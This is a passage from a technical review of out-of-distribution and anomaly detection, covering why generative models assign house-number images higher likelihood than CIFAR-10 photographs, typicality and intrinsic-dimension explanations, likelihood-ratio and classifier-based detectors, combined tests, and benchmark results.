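A GLOW model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher densities to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images. Another GLOW, trained on the small pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, assigned higher densities to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to the clothing. The researchers had expected the unfamiliar images to score lower. The table gives average bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

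| GLOW trained on | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph.

The whole range of SVHN scores is shifted upwards, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of model, at every stage of GLOW's training, and after averaging five separately trained GLOWs. The reversal does not occur when GLOW is trained on SVHN, where CIFAR-10 photographs get lower densities than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. That model never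 generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it rates house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Below chance, not at chance

The low-density rule does much worse than chance when P is CIFAR-10 and Q is SVHN. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.026, and *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.063. Both used normalizing flows, a family of models that includes GLOW and computes densities through an invertible map from images to Gaussian noise. Flagging high densities instead would have given AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.937. The model's density therefore separates the two collections well, but the low-density rule flags the wrong side, as the lower-tail test does against N(2,1). This failure differs from the one in Proposition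 1 of Zhang and colleagues, which gives every statistic an alternative with an AUROC of 0.5.

Because of the trade-off in power, samples from some alternatives must usually have higher density under P than samples from P itself, even when the density is exact. This can happen with a simple alternative. Suppose P consists of 3,072 independent N(0,1) values, and Q differs only in that each value has variance 0.8. The low-density rule has an AUROC of 0.46 on a single value, but the small differences add up, and over all 3,072 values the AUROC falls below one in a billion.

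Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that something similar happens with the house numbers in SVHN. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They derived the effect for a restricted GLOW by approximating its log-density with a quadratic function, and confirmed that making images greyer raises their density.

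The impossibility result therefore allows such a reversal but does not predict it for images of house numbers. The explanations differ on whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is high at these images or only the model's estimate of that density is high.

### Dense regions that hold little probability

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that an input can have high density and still be very unlike anything the model generates. They used the *typical set*, which for a single input contains every x with

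|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x) under P, and ε is a small tolerance. For a batch of inputs, the average of −log p(x) over the batch replaces the single value.

The 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian shows that a point can have high density and still be atypical. Density is highest at the centre, where the log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension above that of an average sample. But nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, because volume grows so quickly with distance. The probability of a sample landing within half the usual distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁰. If the centre is a uniformly grey image, samples from this Gaussian practically never look like it. Similarly, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

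The *typical-set hypothesis* holds that foreign images can lie in regions where the density is high but the model's samples almost never fall, so a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on small batches. With a GLOW trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of 1%, their test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten. The test could not reliably reject foreign images when their average density nearly matched that of the training data, as with CIFAR-10 images under a GLOW trained on celebrity faces.

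Kim and Yoon report that a typicality score for single images raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.89 against SVHN but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.36 against CelebA, using the same model trained on CIFAR-10 both times.

Zhang and colleagues object that nothing makes the typical set the right one to accept. They consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with probability 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails has probability 4 × 10⁻²⁵. But there are about 2 × 10²³ such sequences, so the typical set consists of sequences with close to 75 heads and excludes the all-heads sequence.

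Replacing one sequence in the typical set, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the all-heads sequence gives a set with the same number of members and a slightly higher total probability. Under this new set, all heads counts as normal and the removed sequence counts as an anomaly. If being small and probable justifies accepting the typical set, it justifies accepting the new one too. The typical set differs in that its members are all nearly equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this property.

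The objection is right about small size and high probability. A builder may still prefer to flag all heads, but this assumes something about Q: that a coin stuck on heads is a more plausible fault than a machine that always produces 75 heads followed by 25 tails. The typicality test's success against SVHN does not show that the true density is high there, because the test will also flag house numbers if a faulty model gives them densities that are far too high and therefore far from the average.

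### How a small leak can reverse the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher likelihoods to error in the model. They think CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, so a correct model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers zero density. Their example shows that misplacing a little probability is enough to reverse the ranking.

Let P be uniform over 1,000,000 points, so each has probability 10⁻⁶. Another 10,000 points are foreign and have probability zero under P. A model moves 1% of the total probability from the first group to the second and spreads it evenly:

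each point of P: 0.99 / 1,000,000 = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶,

each foreign point: 0.01 / 10,000 = 1.00 × 10⁻⁶.

Every foreign point is now slightly more probable than every point of P, so the low-probability rule's AUROC falls from 1 with the true distribution to 0 with the model. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still points of P, and its average log-probability on data from P has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 foreign points instead of 10,000, moving slightly more than 0.01% of the probability to them would reverse the ranking.

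The bits-per-dimension figures suggest that the leak in real models is far smaller still. A GLOW trained on SVHN needs 2.06 bits per dimension for house numbers, or about 6,300 bits per image. This suggests at most about 2⁶³⁰⁰ typical house-number images. The GLOW trained on CIFAR-10 gives each of them a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁰⁰, so together they receive about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the model's probability. The estimate is rough, because scores vary from image to image, but it explains why nobody sees the model generate a house number. No sample of realistic size from P could show whether the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is an error. Removing it would improve the model's average score on photographs by a similarly tiny amount, so maximum-likelihood training, which rewards only high density on the training images, does almost nothing to correct it.

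To check whether existing models could do better, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. Adding a penalty for high likelihood on MNIST digits to the training objective raised the AUROC to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1550 to −1562. Both figures are averages over five training runs.

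Two models can fit clothing almost equally well and still rank digits in opposite ways, so a good fit to P does not show that a model's densities are right elsewhere. The second model does not solve detection with an unknown alternative, because its training included images from Q. The result shows that PixelCNN++ can represent a suitable density for this known Q, but not how much power the model has against other alternatives.

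### Do the supports overlap?

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of disjoint supports by arguing that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. They concede that the assumption cannot be tested.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that slight Gaussian noise in the photographs would make the supports overlap. They are also somewhat sceptical of intuition about disjoint supports, because intuition about high-dimensional geometry has been wrong before. They instead attribute the failures to an unstated choice of coordinates.

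Noise does make the distributions overlap, but this overlap does not make house numbers likely. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by a root-mean-square difference of at least ten levels per pixel value. Its density under the noisy distribution is then lower than a typical photograph's by a factor of more than e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the low-density rule still works almost perfectly. Kim and Yoon added uniform noise no wider than one brightness step, as many do when fitting continuous densities to images, and such noise never turns one digital image into another.

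The choice of coordinates is also an incomplete explanation. PixelCNN, one of the three kinds of model in the 2018 experiments, assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values. A change of coordinates does not affect these probabilities, yet PixelCNN also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10. The theorems of Le Lan and Dinh do not show that pixel coordinates caused this failure.

### Fewer dimensions, less volume

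Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can assign a region very high density but almost no probability. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and a thin layer around such a surface has very little volume.

A mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions illustrates this. The first has 99% of the probability and a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The second, far away, has the remaining 1% and a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. Although the second produces only one sample in a hundred, the density at its centre is ten times that at the centre of the first. The effect can be far larger in image space, where a region that is ten times thinner in 1,000 of the 3,072 directions has a volume smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2³³⁰⁰. This factor matches the gap in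 likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

This account also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied than house numbers and fill so much volume that a model trained on house numbers would often generate them if it gave them very high densities.

Kamkari and colleagues turned the idea into a detector. It estimates the *local intrinsic dimension* around each image, which is the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out. It flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local dimension is low. They tested it on flows and on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

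| P and Q | Flow, density only | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

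The AUROCs for two thresholds somewhat overstate achievable performance. They are calculated with the pair of thresholds that catches the most foreign images at each false positive rate, and a builder could not choose that pair without knowing Q. The improvement still supports the claim that these foreign images have high density but low local dimension under the model.

### Entropy, noise and tables of data

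Two papers from February 2026 start from an identity that Kim and Yoon credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Write P̂ for the model and p̂ for its density. Then

average of log p̂ under P − average of log p̂ under Q = KL(Q,P̂) − KL(P,P̂) + H(Q) − H(P).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q,P̂) is the average under Q of log[q(x)/p̂(x)]. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a well-fitted model P̂, KL(P,P̂) is small, so foreign images score higher on average when the entropy of the training distribution P exceeds that of the foreign distribution Q by more than KL(Q,P̂).

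Lower entropy can explain the foreign images' higher likelihoods only if the two distributions' supports overlap or the model has errors. If the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, KL(Q,P̂) is infinite, and no difference in entropy can reverse the scores.

Kim and Yoon tested whether raising the entropy of foreign images would restore the expected ranking. They first added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, and the AUROC of a GLOW trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the noise reached about two and a half brightness levels. In practice, the foreign images are not labeled, so their method, SPEM, uses a separate network, trained on a large general photograph collection, to measure how closely each image resembles the in-distribution images. It adds more noise to images that resemble them less, then computes the flow's density. SPEM raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN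 from 0.026 to 0.992.

Most of this gain comes from the similarity measure. When Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUROC was 0.994. The similarity score without any flow reached 0.995, and it matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better than similarity alone. In a test with artificially weak similarity scores, SPEM reached 0.78 to 0.82, while similarity alone reached 0.76. But that test used SVHN as P, where the flow's density alone scores at least 0.995.

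The experiments show that noise lowers the density a flow assigns to an image, but they do not isolate entropy as the cause. Besides raising entropy, noise makes a house-number image less like anything the model fits well, which raises KL(Q,P̂). Kim and Yoon's bound leaves that term out because they cannot control it without knowing Q.

The other paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026), looks at data in tables, such as medical measurements. It compares the low-density rule, using a simple flow, with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, and scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.47).

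They count a failure as counterintuitive only if most competing detectors beat the flow and every one that does wins by a large margin. No dataset met this definition, but the second condition is very strict because a single narrow win rules a dataset out. On yeast, seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow, one by only 0.0002. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more persuasive because it does not depend on the definition.

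Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and correlation. Most of their tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as P and SVHN as Q, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Reducing the dimension weakened the separation in both directions, as in the Gaussian example, where a slight difference in variance has little effect on one value but a large effect on 3,072 values together. However, tables and images also differ in their choice of Q. Anomalies in a table may be more spread out than normal records, whereas house numbers are less varied than photographs.

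### What depends on the model

The true density of P at an image does not depend on which model a researcher trains. In Kamkari and colleagues' results, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.085 against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, while a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.952. At least one of these models must badly misestimate how likely the characters are relative to clothing. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which replacing GLOW's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones improved detection on the problematic pairs but worsened the fit to P. Convolutional models seem to learn local patterns that many image collections share, which would explain why they wrongly assign high density to other natural images.

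The models' own samples are further evidence that the models don't match P. If a model matched P, its samples would have the same range of densities as held-out images. Kamkari and colleagues found that the samples almost always scored lower than both held-out and foreign images, even with models trained on MNIST, which rank foreign images correctly. There was already some sign of this mismatch in the typicality experiments, where the test worked markedly better when Nalisnick and colleagues computed the average density from training images instead of from the model's samples.

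Kamkari and colleagues instead use the result to argue, against Zhang and colleagues, that the low-density rule can fail even when the model fits well. If we take the generated images as P, the model is exact by definition, yet the rule still fails against foreign images. This is true of the distribution the model learned, which may already contain the leak, but it does not show that the distribution of real photographs behaves the same way. The result also does not hold for every model, since the pretrained GLOW that Zhang and colleagues used as a known P gave its own samples higher densities than celebrity faces.

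The evidence favours model error as the reason these images score so highly. The images occupy a small volume, which explains why the error raises the training loss so little and almost never shows up in generated images. The evidence for model error is strongest for Fashion-MNIST, where different models give conflicting results. It is weaker for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because every conventionally trained model in these comparisons gives SVHN images higher likelihood after training on CIFAR-10, and no feasible sample of photographs could show whether the true density at those images is zero or merely tiny. Researchers have no good explanation yet for why diffusion models give their own samples such low densities.

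## Which alternatives do common detectors assume, and do benchmarks show it?

Every detector that scores inputs is the best possible test against some alternative. Suppose a detector flags inputs with a high score s(x), and let Q have the density

q(x) = p(x) × exp(s(x)) / C,

where C makes the total probability 1. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) rises with s(x), so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no test of the same size has more power against this Q. Samples from Q resemble samples from P, except that high-scoring inputs are more common. For the low-density rule, s(x) is −log p(x), so q(x) is constant and Q is the uniform alternative.

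The formula requires C to be finite. Any other increasing function could replace the exponential, so each score is optimal for a family of alternatives, and choosing a score means choosing that family.

### Ratios to a background distribution

Detectors that divide one density by another make their alternative explicit. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built one to detect DNA from unknown bacteria. They trained a density model on fragments from ten known classes and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. Flagging fragments with low density had an AUROC of only 0.626. The density depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a fragment, which can be similar in different bacteria.

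They then trained a second model on a background distribution made by mutating these in-distribution fragments, usually by replacing 10% to 20% of the letters at random. Their detector flags an input when the ratio of its density under the first model to its density under the second is low. Both models learn the overall letter frequencies, which roughly cancel in the ratio, so what remains reflects the finer patterns that mutation destroys.

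The AUROC rose to 0.755 for the bacteria. The same method raised it from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not explain these gains on images, because the digits in MNIST and SVHN are not mutated versions of the training images. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell original images from mutated ones. An ideal classifier of this kind would rank inputs by the same likelihood ratio, but the trained classifier's AUROC against MNIST was 0.455. The method's success on digits must therefore depend on how the density models extrapolate to images unlike any in their training data.

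The method also relied on some knowledge of outliers. Ren and colleagues tuned it on greyscale photographs before testing it on house numbers, and on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing it on later ones. Among the clothing images, typical shirts and bags had the highest ratios, and striped dresses and sandals with high ropes had the lowest, so the method would not flag a faulty camera that kept sending the same plain shirt.

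*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an image compressor as the background model. Its score is the generative model's bits per dimension minus the size of the compressed file in the same units. A compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly gives it probability 2 to the power −L, so the score is a log-likelihood ratio. The alternative in this ratio favours images that compress well, which makes the score a practical stand-in for the universal test based on the shortest program.

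They chose this background after an experiment with random noise. Averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks made the images simpler, and their likelihood under a GLOW model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues divided an image's likelihood under the in-distribution model by its likelihood under a general model, a GLOW trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. That dataset is a very broad collection of small pictures, so the assumed alternative is roughly "any natural image". They found that GLOWs trained on different photograph collections ranked images in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96, because local features such as smoothness dominate the likelihood. Dividing by the general model's likelihood removes much of the effect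 of these shared features.

The table gives their AUROCs for a GLOW trained on P, with four choices of background.

| P and Q | None (density alone) | PNG compressor | General GLOW | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

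Subtracting the compressed size makes simple images look more like outliers and complex images less like them. The PNG column shows that this helps when house numbers are the outliers and hurts when they are the in-distribution data.

The general GLOW avoids this loss, but the last column shows that results also depend on which model represents the alternative. The general PixelCNN++ was trained on the same broad collection, so it represents the same alternative, yet the AUROC against SVHN falls to 0.166. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-10 photographs much better than GLOW does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so the ratio makes ordinary photographs look suspicious.

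Serrà and colleagues reported a higher AUROC of 0.950 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using a different compressor. But Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that this result compares SVHN images with the CIFAR-10 images the model was trained on. Even new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 when compared with those training images, where 0.5 would be correct, so some of the reported separation comes from the model having already seen the training images.

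Bergamin and colleagues object that all three methods need extra knowledge about the outliers, because someone has to choose the mutations, the compressor or the general collection. The impossibility results imply that a choice of this kind is unavoidable.

### Confidence and distance in feature space

A detector based on classifier confidence flags inputs whose highest class probability is low. It is the best test against alternatives that contain more ambiguous inputs than P does, such as digits halfway between a four and a nine, but a poor test against new objects that strongly resemble one known class.

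Distance-based detectors use the classifier's internal features. The common Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class, dividing the deviation in each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. If the features follow a single Gaussian under P, thresholding this distance is the best test against a Gaussian with the same centre that is wider by the same factor in every direction.

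The distance is much less able to detect a change in one direction. Suppose there are 100 independent N(0,1) features and Q raises the mean of the first by 3. A test of size 0.05 that uses only the first feature has power 0.91. The distance over all 100 features has power 0.16, because random variation in the other 99 hides the change.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both families measure the wrong thing. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither is a measure of whether the input came from another distribution. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because it never had to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes.

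A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

With larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, they tried to separate two causes of error. First they trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, to see whether the features contained enough information to tell the two apart. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder out-of-distribution collections from the in-distribution images. Then they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for each Q, which raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. Using the 32 leading directions computed with one collection of new object classes improved detection of that collection but worsened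 detection of textures and of plants and animals.

The second experiment shows the trade-off among alternatives in real features, since the classifier and P stayed the same. The first is less conclusive because the shortfall that Li and colleagues call irreducible is that of a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one might separate features that a linear one cannot.

Confidence-based detectors made errors in both directions. The classifiers gave low confidence to ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects, although these photographs come from P. They gave striped textures the same confidence as ordinary photographs, so detection was near chance. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors of size 0.05 missed more than 60% of foreign images on average.

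Confidence-based detectors did even worse with a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate. When set to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs, they flagged less than 5% of the inputs from one other sentence-pair dataset and less than 8% from another. But one of these datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confidence there may often be justified.

Whether such cases count as errors depends on the detector's purpose. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the aim is to flag untrustworthy outputs of a particular model, and that a definition based only on the input distribution describes outlier detection. If so, it is reasonable to flag a photograph that the classifier cannot label, even when it comes from P. Confidence is then a sensible statistic for testing whether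 the model's output is trustworthy, which is a different hypothesis from whether the input came from P.

Li and colleagues also say that detection is not fundamentally difficult and that current methods are designed to answer the wrong question. This is true for distinguishing dogs from cars and trucks, where the alternative is known. But no test can guarantee better-than-chance detection when the alternative could be any other distribution, so replacing confidence with a more direct statistic would not be enough.

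### Larger models and example outliers

Larger models learn more features, so they could miss fewer alternatives. Li and colleagues tested a range of models up to DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on internet-scale data. Detection generally improved with scale, but slowly. Even with the largest model, the linear classifier's AUROC on the collection of new object classes was more than five percentage points short of perfect, and the best ordinary detector remained well below the linear classifier. One would expect the wider gap, between the detector and the classifier, if the features contain useful information that the detector's builder cannot select without knowing Q.

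More training data from P does not help choose those features. Some methods flag inputs whose predictions are uncertain because the training data leave the classifier's parameters uncertain. In Li and colleagues' test, this uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, and detection got worse.

Other detectors train on example outliers. A network that learns to separate these from P estimates the likelihood ratio between P and the examples' distribution. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

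*Outlier exposure* instead trains the classifier to be unsure about such examples. With CIFAR-10 as P and photographs of other objects as the examples, it improved detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. For a user who wants the classifier to cope with noise or a new camera, that loss of accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

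### Combining detectors

A detector that combines many scores to cover the alternatives each one misses is still one test with one rejection region, so all the earlier limits apply to it.

The simplest combination runs k tests at size α/k and flags an input if any of them does. Its total size is at most α, but each test has a stricter threshold than it would have alone. The table compares the power of this combination with that of two other tests, at a size of about 0.05, for 100 independent N(0,1) features.

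| Test | Feature 1 raised by 3 | Feature 50 raised by 3 | All variances 1.5 | All variances 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values of feature 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| High values of any feature | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The combined test in the last row has about half the power of the right single test but avoids the near-total failure of the wrong one. With 10 features instead of 100, its power against one raised feature would be 0.68. It has the highest power in the table only when feature 50 rises, and a test of that feature alone would reach 0.91. It misses the last alternative completely because none of its component tests measures whether deviations are unusually small.

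Magesh and colleagues give a similar example with two scores that are independent N(0,1) variables under P. If one mean rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the distribution of the sum does not change, so a test on the sum has power 0.05 at size 0.05. Magesh and colleagues' rule, which combines a separate test on each score, has power 0.17. If both means rise by 1, the test on the sum has more power than the combined tests, 0.41 against 0.32.

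This approach combined 11 scores from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis distances and feature correlations from five layers each, plus the energy score. At a false positive rate of 10%, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of images from each of four other datasets. The Mahalanobis distance from one layer detected 82.8% to 91.0%, the summed feature correlations 92.3% to 96.0%, and the energy score 73.2% to 81.2%.

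The combination therefore beat each baseline and also varied less. This is possible because the scores contain different information, so their combination can be closer to the likelihood ratio than any one of them. But adding scores does not always help. With another classifier, distances and energy together detected 98.1% of ImageNet images, and adding the feature correlations lowered this to 97.2%.

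Magesh and colleagues guarantee the false positive rate, but state that no guarantee on power is possible without information about the alternatives. Their experiments cannot provide that guarantee either. The experiments followed the same test protocol as the papers that introduced the individual scores, so results on these benchmarks probably influenced which scores were available to combine.

Bergamin and colleagues used two statistics from generative models, the typicality test and a *score statistic* based on the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. They computed a p-value for each, the share of in-distribution inputs with a more extreme result. They then combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms.

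Tests of the combination used five models on each of two dataset pairs, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The combination had a higher AUROC than the worse of its two parts in all ten cases, and than the better part in six. For one model trained on Fashion-MNIST, typicality alone had an AUROC of 0.488 and the combination 0.938. In the least favourable case, combining lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860.

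Their own theoretical example also shows the limit. In it, P is a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, and Q is P restricted to points whose coordinates are all positive. With two inputs from the same source, the score statistic detects Q but typicality does not. With a single input, both statistics depend only on the input's distance from the origin. That distance has the same distribution under P and Q, so no combination of the two statistics can beat chance.

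### What average scores on benchmarks can show

A benchmark fixes a list of alternatives, so a detector that performs well on all of them does not contradict the impossibility results. An average AUROC well above 0.5 means the collected anomalies mostly lie where the detector gives high scores.

ADBench, published in 2022, compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, mostly tables of measurements. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) summarise its main findings in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*. No unsupervised algorithm was statistically better than the rest, and the best one depended on the type of anomaly. For local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with nearby points, the best algorithm compared the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. For global anomalies, which lie far from all normal data, the best algorithm measured the distance to a point's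 nearest neighbours.

A newer comparison, of 46 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, has a clearer leader. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues, October 2026) reports that its own method, KCM, had the highest mean AUROC, 0.871. KCM ranked first on only five datasets but in the top five on 21. The next two methods averaged 0.865 and 0.860, and a test on the ranks found no significant difference among the three.

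KCM predicts each input as a weighted average of nearby training points and flags inputs that are far from their prediction. Its score provably grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data, but the proof doesn't cover anomalies that lie among the normal points. KCM's AUROC was 0.550 on one medical dataset, but its high average AUROC suggests that anomalies in these tables usually lie away from normal records.

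The changing winners are weaker evidence for a trade-off than they would be if only Q changed, because P also differs between datasets. Training length also affects the rankings. De Melo Costa and colleagues found that several neural detectors became worse the longer they trained. On a heart-monitoring dataset, an autoencoder's AUROC dropped 0.128 from its peak by the end of training, although its training loss kept falling. It had learned to reconstruct anomalies as well as normal records.

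Another detector, TCCM, averaged 0.867 in its original paper but 0.843 in a later comparison, which ran it on the same datasets without tuning the length of training. The difference is more than twice the gap between first and third place in that comparison.

### One ledger, several kinds of anomaly

Comparing alternatives within one dataset gives better evidence. Gronewald and colleagues did this in October 2026 with company accounts, where an auditor has time to check only the most suspicious entries. They inserted five kinds of anomaly into real ledgers, including extreme amounts, extreme payment periods and accounts that appear nowhere else. The largest ledger had about 280,000 entries, of which 1.5% were anomalies.

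Three detectors that flag poorly reconstructed entries each found an average of 98 anomalies there in the 100 entries they ranked highest. On average, at least 95.8 of those 98 were entries with a never-used account. A nearest-neighbour detector found about a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds. It scored higher (at least 0.284, against at most 0.226 for the other three) on a measure that caps the credit for each kind at an equal share of the 100 checks.

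The way the ledger encoded accounts caused part of this result. Each main account had its own column, so a new main account stood out. The encoding represented the account on the other side of an entry mostly by its frequency, and detectors largely missed new accounts there. These two anomalies are almost the same kind, so the encoding and the detector both affect which alternatives are easy to find.

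A public synthetic ledger with eight kinds of anomaly showed a similar pattern. Two simple detectors that score each field separately found at least one example of every kind within the first 1,386 entries. The nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, but it didn't find a payment matched to an unrelated transaction until position 4,641.

Not all such misses come from a trade-off between alternatives. A classifier trained on labelled anomalies also missed the mismatched payments in its first 1,000 entries. Gronewald and colleagues attribute this to the data format, which presents each entry separately and so hides how entries relate to each other.

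Feedback from an auditor did little to broaden the search. Retraining a detector on the auditor's decisions raised the number of anomalies found in 100 checks from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of kinds of anomaly rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The auditor could label only entries that the detector had already ranked highly, so the feedback contained little information about the kinds the detector missed.

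### Near and far outliers

Researchers often order alternatives by their distance from the known data and expect nearer ones to be harder to detect. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in bacteria. The correlation between a new class's genetic distance from the known classes and its AUROC was 0.57 for their likelihood ratio, but 0.28 for a group of 20 classifiers. When Bergamin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as P, the combined statistic scored between 0.68 and 0.87 against SVHN, but between 0.55 and 0.58 against CIFAR-100 with the PixelCNN++ and GLOW models.

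A density fitted to classifier features scored 0.87 against CIFAR-100, so the low scores on that pair are not explained by overlap between P and Q, which would limit every detector. Nearness also depends on the features. For example, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.942 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST but 0.525 for the new bacteria, where density alone reached 0.626.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, reported cases where greater similarity made outliers easier to detect. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink or colour charts. Detection was usually better when the mark was closer in colour to the reddish lesion. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. From similar to dissimilar colours,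 performance dropped by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 points for those based on confidence.

The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts to rule out other differences between the photographs, and most detectors again did worse on the dissimilar colours.

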